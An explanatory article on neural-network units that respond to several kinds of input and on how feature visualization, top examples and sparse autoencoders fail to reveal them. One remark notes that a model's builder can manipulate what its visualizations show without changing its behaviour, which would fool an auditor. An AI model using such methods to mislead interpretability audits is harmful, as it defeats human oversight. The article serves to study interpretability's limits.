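# Units that respond to several kinds of input, and how interpretability methods miss them

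## What it means for a unit to respond to several kinds of input

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by computing many intermediate numbers in successive layers. Training adjusts the weights that connect these numbers, but nobody decides in advance what each number will represent. Interpretability researchers try to work this out afterwards. One of their oldest procedures is to pick a single number, find out which inputs make it large, and give it a name such as "curve detector", "dog-head detector" or "detector of the word 'blue'".

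A unit's name is often incomplete, because many units respond strongly to several quite different kinds of input and the usual methods of inspecting them tend to find only one. This may be only a nuisance in a photo classifier. It matters more when an auditor wants to know whether a model has learned the goal its makers intended, and finds a unit that seems to track that goal. If the unit also responds to something else, the auditor can infer little from its name about what the model will do when that other input appears.

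### Units, activations and response clusters

A unit is any single number, inside a network or at its output, that somebody treats as a detector. It can be a neuron (one of the numbers a layer produces), a channel (which in an image network applies one detector at every position in the picture), or the score a classifier gives to a class such as "bell pepper". Each unit is a function $u$ that takes an input $x$ and returns a number $u(x)$, its activation on that input. In a language model, $x$ is a passage of text plus a position in it, because the unit takes a new value at every token (a word or piece of a word).

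Now fix a threshold $\tau$ and collect the inputs that drive the unit at least that hard:

$$S_\tau = \{x : u(x) \ge \tau\}$$

A response cluster is a group of similar inputs in $S_\tau$ that is separated from any other such group by inputs with lower activation. If all inputs were laid out on a map, with similar ones close together, activation as the height of the ground and $\tau$ as sea level, the response clusters would be the islands.

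The number of separate groups of inputs that a unit responds to depends on the activation threshold $\tau$. Lowering $\tau$ may join two groups by including inputs that lie between them, or it may add a new group elsewhere, so the count can rise or fall. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a language model neuron that fires strongly on text about the Titanic and weakly on stories of other voyages and on steam engines and other technology of the period. Whether that neuron detects one thing or several depends partly on $\tau$.

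The number of kinds of input a unit responds to depends just as much on how similarity is measured. Two photographs of the same shop, one by day and one by night, differ in nearly every pixel, so a comparison based on pixels would put them far apart. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) instead compared images by their activations in the last hidden layer of an image classifier. They compressed each image's 4,096 activations to 50 numbers and then to two, and ran a standard clustering algorithm on the result. That algorithm returns as many groups as the user asks for. They asked for ten and left the true number of groups as an open question. The same problem arises with language. Cammarata mentions closely related idioms in two languages, which one reader would count as one kind of input and another would count as two.

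The word "multimodal" is ambiguous here. Statisticians use it for a distribution with several peaks, and in that sense a unit with several response clusters would be multimodal. In machine learning it nearly always means "handling both images and text", but a unit can have several response clusters in a network that handles only images.

### Five cases that are easy to confuse

The "grocery store" score in Nguyen and colleagues' classifier is high for both storefronts and rows of produce. This is not a fault, since both are what people mean by a grocery store. When a unit's response clusters all belong to the same human concept, each cluster is a facet of that concept.

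Image networks also contain neurons that fire on both poetry and dice, and no everyday concept covers both. A unit is polysemantic if its response clusters belong to concepts that people regard as unrelated. The most famous one responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) made it the standard example. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, sets a stricter test, under which a neuron is polysemantic only if it is strongly active for two distinct concepts and changing those activations alters the model's behaviour with respect to both. The second condition excludes a neuron whose activation rises for dice if nothing later in the network uses that rise.

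Some units only look polysemantic. Nguyen and colleagues found a unit that responded most strongly to images of things such as turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks, and suggested the label "something underwater". They tried two further methods but could not tell whether it detects that one broad concept or a real mixture. The difficulty may lie with the observer, because a unit could track a single concept that people have no word for and still seem to respond to several. Barez and colleagues allow for such concepts, defining a concept as a reusable piece of information that need not have any natural human description.

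Words with two senses cause a different confusion. "Bank" can mean a financial institution or the side of a river, so a unit that fired on every occurrence of the word would have two response clusters on a map arranged by meaning but one on a map arranged by spelling. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a similar case in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One neuron helps to produce the name "John" both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but the neuron adds the same thing to the output each time.

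Finally, a unit can respond to different concepts at different strengths. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found neurons in small artificial networks with a large weight for one "primary" feature and smaller weights for one or more others. The primary feature causes nearly all of such a neuron's highest activations, and the mixture shows only at lower ones. They note that researchers had already seen this pattern in language models, where many neurons seem to respond to a single concept at high activations but respond to other things at lower ones. Of the five cases, this is the most likely to mislead someone who inspects only the strongest responses, because those responses are consistent with a single concept.

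The boundaries between these cases are blurry, and some depend on human judgement about which things belong together. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to sorting neurons by the meaning of the texts that activate them in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. They argue that responses that look unrelated at first may turn out to share a regularity once one knows what the network does with them. They therefore group a neuron's activations by which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons it affects.

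### Why one unit ends up with several clusters

A class score responds to several kinds of input because its label covers things that look different. Nguyen and colleagues' network was trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose "bell pepper" class includes peppers of several colours, alone or in groups, whole or cut open. Training pushes the score up for all of them, and a score that rose for only one kind would be a bad classifier because it would miss the others.

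Later layers of the network discard variation that earlier layers keep. Nguyen and colleagues found no noticeable facets in the first two layers. From the third layer on, a unit's facets differed slightly in rotation, pose and colour. In higher layers they differed in the number of objects, and in the highest layers in the type of object. A unit whose response doesn't depend on colour or viewpoint will respond to inputs that differ in both, so its strong responses spread out over the map.

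Neither of these accounts for poetry and dice. The leading explanation for such neurons is superposition, which means that a network stores more features than it has neurons, as overlapping directions in activation space. (Activation space has one axis per neuron; a feature here is a property of the input that the network represents.) Elhage and colleagues showed that this can happen by training very small networks to squeeze a list of feature values $x$ through a narrower layer $h$ and then rebuild the list:

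$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

Here $W$ is a table of learned weights, $b$ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The networks kept only as many features as the narrow layer had numbers when most features were present in most inputs, but they kept more when features were sparse, meaning absent from most inputs.

Take three equally important and equally sparse features, A, B and C, and a layer of two neurons. The best arrangement gives the features three directions 120 degrees apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle. One such arrangement, with $b = 0$, looks like this:

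| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| B | −0.87 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | −1 |

To recover a feature, the network measures how far the pair of activations points in that feature's direction. If only A is present, the measurement is 1 for A and −0.5 for each of the others. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the reconstruction is perfect. If A and B are both present, the pair of activations is (0, 1), and the network recovers each feature at half its true strength. The packing therefore causes errors only when features occur together. If each feature occurs independently in 5% of inputs, about one in twenty of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one.

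Neuron 2 rises by the same amount for A and for B, which may have nothing in common. A person who studies neuron 2 alone therefore cannot tell A from B, although the network can, because it uses both neurons together. The triangle's orientation is arbitrary here because the toy layer doesn't apply a nonlinear function to each of its two numbers separately. Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for layers that do. In toy networks with such layers, the nonlinear function encouraged features to line up with single neurons. Some neurons did represent just one feature, but others still represented several.

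### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Polysemanticity is an observed property of neurons, and superposition is one hypothesis about its cause, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. A neuron can easily be polysemantic without superposition. For example, in a network with two features, A and B, and two neurons, neuron 1 could carry the sum of A and B and neuron 2 their difference. The network has enough neurons to give each feature its own, but neuron 1 still responds to both features. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and others that polysemantic neurons can arise even when features do not outnumber neurons, and they describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis that has not been established.

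Cammarata goes further and argues that superposition was the wrong explanation from the start. The argument is somewhat more credible because it is partly a retraction. The idea of superposition was first introduced with a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in the image classifier InceptionV1, and Cammarata now believes they misread it. Changing the classifier's architecture, while keeping its size and training data the same, made 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. Cammarata instead proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron extends from what it already detects to related things. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would think the neuron responded to an arbitrary mixture.

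Researchers therefore disagree about how common real mixtures are. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron, counted separately) have one main job, roughly 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. Tigges and colleagues likewise report that most neurons in a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, have a single or dominant mode, though some are genuinely polysemantic. They found that neurons exert most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of activations on each pass raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

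That last result comes from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test on 23 open models and found that bigger models need a smaller share of their neurons per token but a larger number of them, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. These counts help show how many neurons one would have to understand, but they don't test the 90% estimate. Shone and Dunlap give the most optimistic number. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But they are counting what a neuron contributes, and their "John" neuron shows that a neuron can make the same contribution in response to unrelated inputs. None of these findings solves the problem for someone who wants to know everything that activates a unit.

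### How researchers find out what a unit detects

Activation maximization searches by optimization for an input that makes the activation as high as possible. For an image network the search usually starts from random noise. The program calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit, changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. Left to itself this produces unrecognizable patterns, so researchers subtract a penalty $R(x)$ for images that look unnatural:

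$$x^* = \arg\max_x \,\big(u(x) - R(x)\big)$$

The resulting picture is a feature visualization. On the map, the search moves uphill from its starting point and stops at the summit it reaches. Olah and colleagues (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, warned that a genuine picture can still mislead, because it may show only one facet of what the unit represents.

The other family of methods uses real inputs. One runs the network over a large dataset, records the unit's activation on every item, sorts the items, and looks at those with the highest values, called the top examples. A person or a language model then writes a description, a short account of what the unit responds to. Real inputs are easier to read than synthetic pictures. They can also show a unit's behaviour across its whole range of activations, which *Feature Visualization* describes as a big advantage of datasets, but in practice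 many readers stop near the top of the list. Some newer tools try to correct for this. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), for example, sorts a language-model neuron's activations into distinct groups by meaning before explaining them.

Sparse autoencoders change the unit instead of the way of looking at it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations $h$ as a longer list of numbers $z$, nearly all of them zero on any given input, and then rebuilds $h$ from $z$. Its standard training objective adds the reconstruction error to a charge for using many or large entries:

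$$\lVert h - D(z)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1, \qquad z = E(h)$$

$E$ is the encoder, $D$ is the decoder, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty. Each entry of $z$ is a new unit, called a sparse feature. In the triangle example above, an ideal sparse autoencoder would replace the two neurons with three units, one each for A, B and C.

Real ones fall short of that. Barez and colleagues list their known faults: they duplicate features, they find different features when training starts from a different random seed, and sometimes a specific feature absorbs a general one, so the general unit doesn't fire on inputs where it should. It is also unclear how much they add. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that ordinary neurons are as sparse a basis for tracing a model's computations as sparse features are. Researchers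 also usually name a sparse feature by reading its top examples, so they can miss a second response cluster as easily as they can in a neuron.

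## What a unit's strongest input can and cannot tell us

Activation maximization and top examples both show us the inputs that activate a unit most strongly. If one of these inputs is a dog's head, we know that the unit responds to dogs, but not whether it responds only to dogs. That depends on its activation on all the inputs nobody has looked at.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, found that a unit's strongest input guarantees almost nothing about how the unit responds to other inputs in a neural network. They support this with a set of theorems and an experiment on one image classifier. These need to be weighed separately, because the theorems only establish what could happen, while the experiment tested an actual network.

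### Predicting a function from its highest and lowest points

Geirhos and colleagues treat a unit as a function $u$ whose input is a list of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1 and whose activation also lies between 0 and 1. In their idealized version, a feature visualization consists of the input with the lowest activation, the input with the highest activation, and the two activations themselves:

$$\Phi(u) = (x_{\min},\, x_{\max},\, u_{\min},\, u_{\max})$$

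This favors the method, since a real search may stop at a lower local maximum. A decoder $D$ is any rule that uses these four items to predict the unit's activation at every other input. It could be an algorithm or a person looking at the pictures, and the proofs put no limit on how capable it is. If visualizations let people understand a unit, some decoder should predict that unit reasonably well.

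One decoder needs no cleverness at all. It ignores the pictures and always guesses the activation halfway between the lowest and the highest. No activation lies outside that range, so the guess is never wrong by more than half of it. This is Proposition 1:

$$\max_x \big|u(x) - D(\Phi(u))(x)\big| \;\le\; \frac{u_{\max} - u_{\min}}{2}$$

Can the pictures improve on that? Take two units that each have a single number as input and run in straight lines between the values in this table:

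| Input $x$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-peak unit | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Two-peak unit | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.1 |

Both units have their minimum of 0 at $x = 0$ and their maximum of 1 at $x = 0.25$, so their visualizations are identical and any decoder must make the same prediction for both. At $x = 0.75$, the prediction with the smallest worst-case error is 0.54, which is off by 0.44 for both units. Even if the decoder only has to classify the activation there as nearer the maximum or the minimum, it gets one of the two units wrong. At a threshold of 0.9, the two-peak unit has two response clusters, but its visualization shows only one of them.

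A neural network can easily compute either function. Writing $r$ for ReLU, the one-peak unit is

$$u_1(x) = 4\,r(x) - 7.6\,r(x - 0.25) + 3.6\,r(x - 0.5)$$

and the two-peak unit is

$$u_2(x) = u_1(x) + 3.52\,r(x - 0.5) - 7.04\,r(x - 0.75).$$

That is three hidden neurons for one peak and four for two.

Theorem 1 is the general version. Take any decoder and any unit $u$ that is a neural network. Then there is another neural network $u'$ with exactly the same visualization for which

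$$\max_x \big|u'(x) - D(\Phi(u'))(x)\big| \;\ge\; \frac{u'_{\max} - u'_{\min}}{2}$$

In the worst case, then, studying the pictures is no better than ignoring them. Theorem 2 extends this to the easier task of deciding which side of the halfway value $m$ an activation falls on. Write $\mathbf{1}[\,\cdot\,]$ for a quantity that is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Unless $u$ is constant, there is again a $u'$ with the same visualization and

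$$\max_x \Big|\,\mathbf{1}[u'(x) > m] - \mathbf{1}[D(\Phi(u'))(x) > m]\,\Big| = 1,$$

which means that the decoder puts at least one input on the wrong side.

The proof of Theorem 1 uses a pair of functions that differ as much as possible between the lowest point and the highest. One stays at the minimum until halfway and then climbs. The other climbs at once, reaches the maximum halfway and stays there. At the midpoint they differ by the entire range, so a single guess must miss one of them by at least half the range. (Both functions have flat stretches, so their extremes aren't unique, but tilting those stretches slightly would fix this at a negligible cost to the bound.)

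Knowing more about the unit in advance helps surprisingly little. Geirhos and colleagues went through increasingly restrictive assumptions:

| What the decoder may assume about the unit | Can it predict the activation, exactly or within a set error? | Can it tell whether the activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
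| It is a network trained to minimize average error | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It consists of flat pieces (piecewise affine) | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls (monotonic) | No | No |
| It curves upwards everywhere (convex) | No | No |
| It is a single flat plane (affine), with two or more inputs | No | No |
| It is a straight line (affine, one input) | Yes | Yes |
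| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

A "no" means that no decoder is guaranteed to be right, though one may still be right about a particular unit. The answer changes for straight lines because two points determine a line, but they don't determine a plane. On the unit square, for example, the functions $x_1$ and $1 - x_2$ both have a minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and a maximum of 1 at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first is 1 and the second is 0. For convex functions, the proof establishes an error of only a quarter of the range instead of half.

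The row about slopes matters most in practice, because researchers can train networks to respond smoothly. If the limit on slope lets the unit climb from its minimum to its maximum in half the distance between them, the pictures are again no better than the uninformed guess. Even a tighter limit is not always enough. Neither unit in the example has a slope steeper than 4, the lowest limit their extremes permit, and they still respond differently at 0.75.

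### Worst cases and typical units

For nearly every unit, then, there is another that has the same strongest input but behaves differently. The theorems don't establish how often training produces such units. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that their counterexamples are functions too simple to dismiss as contrived. An average-case version would require knowing which networks training tends to produce on realistic data, and they leave that as an open problem.

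Their reply is only partly convincing, since a function can be simple to write down but unlikely to result from training. Polysemantic units show that hidden peaks do occur. But if Cammarata is right that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, a decoder that always assumed a single peak would usually be right.

How much this matters depends on what the person wants to know. The theorems measure a decoder by its largest error over all inputs, so a decoder that is right almost everywhere but wrong in one small region still fails. That standard is strict for someone who wants to know what a unit usually detects, but appropriate for an auditor searching for a small region of rare inputs that set off unwanted behaviour. Whoever builds a model can also deliberately create the worst case by manipulating what its visualizations show while leaving its behaviour on ordinary images almost unchanged.

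In a 2021 study by Borowski and others, participants who saw visualizations of a unit's maximum and minimum did better than chance at picking which of two photographs activated the unit more. However, the photographs were an easy pair, one with an extremely high activation and one with an extremely low one. The task didn't ask participants to find a second kind of input that the visualizations gave no hint of. Geirhos and colleagues add that an observer who succeeds on some units must fail on others that have the same visualizations but respond differently to other inputs. This is true, but it matters only if such units occur. The 2021 study also found that people predicted a unit's responses better from strongly activating photographs than from synthetic pictures.

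Geirhos and colleagues tested whether simpler units are easier to interpret, as their theory suggests. They took 84 units of Inception-V1 for which an earlier experiment had measured how well people could use the visualizations. Starting from photographs, they moved step by step towards higher activation and recorded how sharply the direction changed between steps. Units with straighter paths over the first steps were easier for people to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between turning and interpretability. A second measure, which compared the whole path with a straight line, showed essentially no correlation (0.02). They call these results preliminary, and the experiment didn't directly measure how many peaks those units have.

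### How many searches it takes to find a second peak

An obvious remedy is to run the search many times from different random images. A search reaches a second peak only if it starts somewhere that leads uphill to it. Suppose that 2% of starting points do. Each search then misses the peak with probability 0.98, and 20 independent searches all miss it with probability

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67.$$

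Two times out of three, someone who ran 20 searches would get the same kind of picture from all of them and have no reason to suspect anything else. Bringing the risk of a miss below 5% would take 149 searches. When 20 searches all agree, they are good evidence only against other peaks that can be reached from more than about 14% of starting points, because 20 searches would miss a peak reachable from 14% of them about one time in twenty.

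The 2% is an illustration, not a measurement of a real unit. It also has no fixed relation to the height of the second peak or to how common the corresponding images are in the world. A cluster of ordinary photographs could have a tall peak that no search from random noise reaches, in which case more restarts would not help.

Searches from different random images often converge on similar results, as Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune noted in their survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), even though a unit may have several facets. One face-detecting unit, for example, responded to both human and lion faces. To get more varied pictures, researchers have tried adding noise at every step, blocking some of the network's paths while computing how to change the image, starting from averages of image clusters, and penalizing a new picture for resembling an old one. The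 penalty requires a choice of how different two pictures should be and by what measure, a difficulty the survey also raises. A bird with an apron and a bird with candles are different pictures, but they may excite a bird unit for the same reason.

Researchers can partly control which peak the search finds by choosing the starting image. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), a study of sparse features in image generators, describes the search as tending to settle in the nearest interpretable maximum. Its search starts from an image that the generator makes with the feature artificially amplified. This gives more legible pictures, but it probably also favours whichever facet the amplification brings out. The starting image does not always decide the outcome, however. Nguyen and colleagues blended pairs of training photographs from different clusters of a class and began a search from each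 blend. For the "reel" class, some searches departed entirely from the starting image and produced a close-up of a fishing reel, a common facet that the starting image had not suggested.

Using only a few restarts is still common. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies activation maximization to a model of responses in the human cortex, with five restarts for each brain region. For the region known to respond to faces, all the results looked like faces. The picture with the highest activation was not the clearest face, so the paper recommends choosing a representative picture by eye. The agreement between results is good evidence that the modelled region's response to faces is a dominant one. However, five searches would miss a peak reached from only 2% of starting points about 90% of the time, and choosing by eye favours pictures that match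 what the viewer expects.

### Comparing visualizations with photographs inside the network

A visualization of a unit's strongest input can be accurate but incomplete. It may also be unrepresentative of the one thing it does show, if it activates the unit through processing in earlier layers that photographs never produce. Geirhos and colleagues tested for this in Inception-V1. They used units in the last layer because each one is meant to respond to photographs of a known class. They reasoned that a good visualization of the cat unit should activate the preceding layers in roughly the same way as a photograph of a cat.

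To compare two inputs, they took all the activations in one layer and computed Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$. It is 1 if both inputs put those activations in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. They did this for pairs of photographs from the same class, for pairs from different classes, and for visualizations paired with photographs of the same class. They then rescaled the result for visualizations in each layer:

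$$s = \frac{\rho_{\text{visualization}} - \rho_{\text{different}}}{\rho_{\text{same}} - \rho_{\text{different}}}$$

A score of 1 means that the visualization resembles photographs of its class as closely as they resemble each other, and a score of 0 means that it resembles them only as much as photographs from different classes, such as a pizza and an aeroplane, resemble each other. The researchers estimated that comparing every pair of photographs from different classes would take about 1,800 years of computing, so they drew ten classes at random, made ten visualizations for each, and sampled the comparisons.

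The score stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images.

An ordinary change of dataset doesn't explain why visualizations resemble ImageNet photographs so little. The researchers recomputed the two photographic baselines with a newer version of ImageNet, and then with a collection of photographs that contains none of ImageNet's classes. Through most of the network, two same-class photographs from either unfamiliar set still resembled each other far more than visualizations resembled ImageNet photographs. But visualizations may be much stranger than either set, so a sufficiently unusual image might still do as badly.

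The conclusion is still broader than the evidence. The test covers ten last-layer units of one network from the mid-2010s, with a visualization method from 2017, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that other networks may behave differently. The scale is also least informative in layers where photographs of the same class are barely more alike than photographs of different classes, because calculating the score then means dividing by a very small number. Geirhos and colleagues left out a few layers where the gap was below 0.01. The low scores in the middle layers are more informative, because those layers are supposed to respond to parts of objects, which a cat and a good picture of a cat ought to share.

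A visualization could pass this test and still miss a second response cluster. An ordinary photograph of a storefront would score about 1 for the "grocery store" unit but would not show that the unit also responds to rows of produce. Geirhos and colleagues give the related example of a unit that detects grass, in a network whose training data shows every cow standing on grass. If the unit's visualization were a realistic cow on grass, it would pass the test, and the viewer would mistake the unit for a cow detector. They therefore recommend using visualizations to form hypotheses rather than to confirm them, and always together with dataset examples. Their theorems also apply to top examples, since two functions can share their ten highest points and differ elsewhere.

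### Visualizations that stay closer to real images

Newer methods mostly try to make the pictures more natural. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts a synthetic image until its activations have a similar distribution to those of about 50 reference images, instead of maximizing the activation. The reference images can be photographs of a class or the image patches that excite a neuron most. The method compares how strongly each channel responds in several layers.

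VITAL improves greatly on the method that Geirhos and colleagues tested. The image classifier ResNet50 put 99.9% of the pictures VITAL made for its classes in the right class, compared with 21.3% of the older method's. A separate model that matches images with text named the right class for 66.6% of VITAL's pictures, 6.7% of the older method's and 69.1% of real photographs. Görgün and colleagues also mapped the activations just before ResNet50's output for five breeds of dog. The older method's pictures clustered in one spot away from the photographs, which suggests that their strangeness isn't limited to Inception-V1, while VITAL's fell in the middle of the right breeds. VITAL should also do well on the layer-by-layer similarity test, but largely because it is optimized to match the activations of real images.

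Using VITAL, Görgün and colleagues sorted the image patches that most strongly activated single ResNet50 channels into groups and made a picture for each group. One channel yielded pictures of a burrito and a dog's body, and another yielded an abacus and a bell pepper. This is an advantage over a search that returns one picture. But the pictures will miss any kind of input that is absent from VITAL's reference images, so gaps now come from the choice of data rather than from the search.

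*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) uses no reference data. It fills the blanks in a sentence with words, passes the sentence to an image generator, measures how strongly the resulting image excites the target unit, and adjusts the choice of words to raise the activation. The images look realistic and come with a readable prompt, but the procedure still maximizes activation. For each blank, it keeps the word whose images have had the best average result so far, which pushes it towards one answer. It can also find only what a short phrase can describe. Görgün and colleagues point out a problem with generators in general, which is that it becomes unclear which parts of an image come from the network under study and which from the generator.

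Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object to maximization itself. In a space with very many dimensions, the single best point can be quite unlike the points one would typically meet. Coin flips behave in the same way. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 flips is 1,000 heads, but nobody will ever see it. They propose to draw a sample of images instead, from the distribution

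$$q_\beta(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta u(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is how common an image is among natural images and $\beta$ sets how strongly the sampling favours high activations. Of all distributions that reach a given average activation, this one departs least from natural images. To sample from it approximately, they run an image generator that gradually turns noise into a picture and nudge each step towards higher activation.

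In a trial on 100 random sparse features from the image model DINOv3, four people rated how clearly each set of four pictures conveyed a shared meaning, on a scale from 1 to 4. The new method's pictures averaged 2.92, and those from a recent maximization method averaged 1.92. But clearer shared meaning is not quite the right goal for detecting several response clusters, because four pictures that correctly showed two unrelated clusters might well get a low rating.

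The formula itself does better than maximization on the two-peak unit. If all inputs are equally common and $\beta = 10$, about 47% of samples come from the half of the line that contains the second peak, and a set of 20 samples would almost never miss that half. The advantage shrinks if inputs from that half are rare in nature. If they make up only 1% of natural inputs, they make up less than 1% of the samples, and a set of 20 misses them about 84% of the time. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for natural images can also hide unnatural inputs that matter to the model.

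## Evidence from image networks

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced activation maximization, a systematic search for the input that activates a unit most strongly, in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They ran the search nine times per unit, each time from different random pixels. Most searches ended at roughly the same pattern and nearly the same activation. This surprised them because a third-layer unit could have many separate peaks. They concluded that such units appear to have a single peak, or at least that searches from random starts reliably find the same one.

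Erhan and colleagues used networks with three hidden layers and tiny images, either handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels or patches of natural photographs of 12 by 12. When they moved to patches of 20 by 20, the searches no longer gave matching results, and they suspected that the method had worked only because the smaller images were so simple. There were also signs of a problem with the digits. One of their two types of network can generate images, so they fixed a unit at "on" and drew samples from the network. Each unit seemed to produce one or two kinds of digit image, and the average of its samples sometimes looked like two digits laid on top of each other.

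### Starting the search from photographs

By 2016, image classifiers took photographs of 227 by 227 pixels and sorted them into a thousand classes. Nguyen and colleagues proposed a way to find several facets of a unit in such a network, which they called multifaceted feature visualization. It starts the search from a different kind of photograph each time instead of from noise. For a class unit it has six steps, beginning with the clustering outlined earlier:

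1. Run the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class through the network and record each one's layer code, which is its list of 4,096 activations in the last hidden layer.
2. Compress each code to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the codes vary most.
3. Place the photographs on a plane with t-SNE, an algorithm that tries to put items with similar codes close together.
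4. Divide the plane into $k = 10$ clusters with k-means. This algorithm assigns each photograph to the nearest of ten centres, moves each centre to the average position of its photographs, and repeats.
5. In each cluster, average the 15 photographs nearest the centre, pixel by pixel, into one blurry mean image.
6. Run activation maximization from that mean image.

The pictures for a single class could look very different from one another. The cinema unit's pictures showed façades by day and by night, and rows of seats facing a stage. The bell pepper unit's pictures showed a single red pepper on a white background, several red ones together, yellow ones, and green ones on the plant or on a cutting board. The "grocery store" pictures showed rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and a storefront seen from the car park. Some of the "bow tie" pictures showed cats wearing bow ties.

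The network did not always rank the intended class first for these pictures. Its top classes for two of the grocery store pictures were "custard apple" and "fig", with "grocery store" second. Some training photographs labeled "grocery store" show only rows of apples or artichokes, which would lead the network to give such images high scores for both the shop and the produce. The search raises the "grocery store" score but does not lower the "fig" score, while the starting image and the penalty for unnatural pictures keep the result looking like a fruit display. Nguyen and colleagues expect that a search without these constraints would have put "grocery store" first.

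A class unit can have a high activation on an input that the network assigns to another class. Maximizing the class's final probability takes the competing scores into account, but *Feature Visualization* reports that this often raises the probability by making the other classes unlikely, and that it produces worse images.

### Are the clusters in the unit or only in the data?

The ten clusters don't show that a class unit responds to ten kinds of input, since even a perfectly uniform class would yield ten clusters. The clusters also come from photographs that people had already labelled as cinemas or peppers, and cinemas have insides and outsides regardless of what a network learns about them.

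The evidence about the unit comes from the last step, where a search that began with a blurry interior produced a clearer interior. If the cinema unit responded only to façades, the search should have moved towards a façade. The searches often changed details, such as the number of ostriches, so the result was not just a copy of the starting image. Still, a starting image can leave traces that contribute little to the activation. Comparing the unit's average activation on the photographs in each cluster would have been a more direct test.

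The searches that left their starting point are harder to interpret. One cluster in the bell pepper class contained stuffed peppers, but when Nguyen and colleagues started from a stuffed or cut-open pepper, the search produced a whole one. They suggest three possible reasons: the two kinds of image share so many details that the starting image couldn't keep the search nearby, the network never learned to associate stuffing with peppers, or whole peppers are so common in training that searches from a wide range of starting images end at them. Only the second would mean that the unit ignores stuffing, and the absence of stuffed peppers from the resulting pictures isn't enough to tell which reason is right.

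More troublingly, a search for the "reel" class that started from a photograph of a fish on grass added more fish instead of fishing reels. Many training photographs of reels also contain fish, so the unit may well have learned to respond to fish as evidence of a reel. This is only one example, but nobody would expect this kind of response from the unit's name.

### Hidden units

Because hidden units have no labelled class to draw photographs from, Nguyen and colleagues clustered the 1,000 images that activated each unit most, out of 50,000 that the network had not trained on. They used whole images or patches, depending on how much of the image can affect the unit. They saw no distinct facets in the first two layers, and increasingly different ones from the third layer up.

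This trend is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure it. The published examples were picked by hand to show variety, and the paper doesn't count facets across a random sample of units. Part of the trend follows from how the network is built. A unit in the first layer receives input from only a small patch of the image, so it can't have one facet for a close-up of an ostrich's face and another for a pair of ostriches in the distance.

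The layer-6 unit that responded to turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks is the most puzzling case. Its 1,000 images also included bells, human faces and trucks, yet the search produced something like a turtle wearing goggles from almost any starting image, even an average of faces or cars. Most of these images contain a rounded outline that vaguely resembles goggles, and the unit may be responding to that. For another layer-6 unit, the search produced a "yellow dog" blended with a bathtub from starting images as different as a white photocopier and a truck. Penalizing the search for moving away from the starting image's layer code did not help in preliminary trials.

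Erhan and colleagues had suspected a single peak because of this kind of convergence. Here it occurred in units that respond strongly to very different photographs. These units may really have one peak, with the photocopier and the truck sharing some feature with the dog, or they may have other peaks that the search cannot reach or stay on. The pictures from the search are consistent with both explanations, so the evidence that these units respond to several kinds of input comes almost entirely from the photographs.

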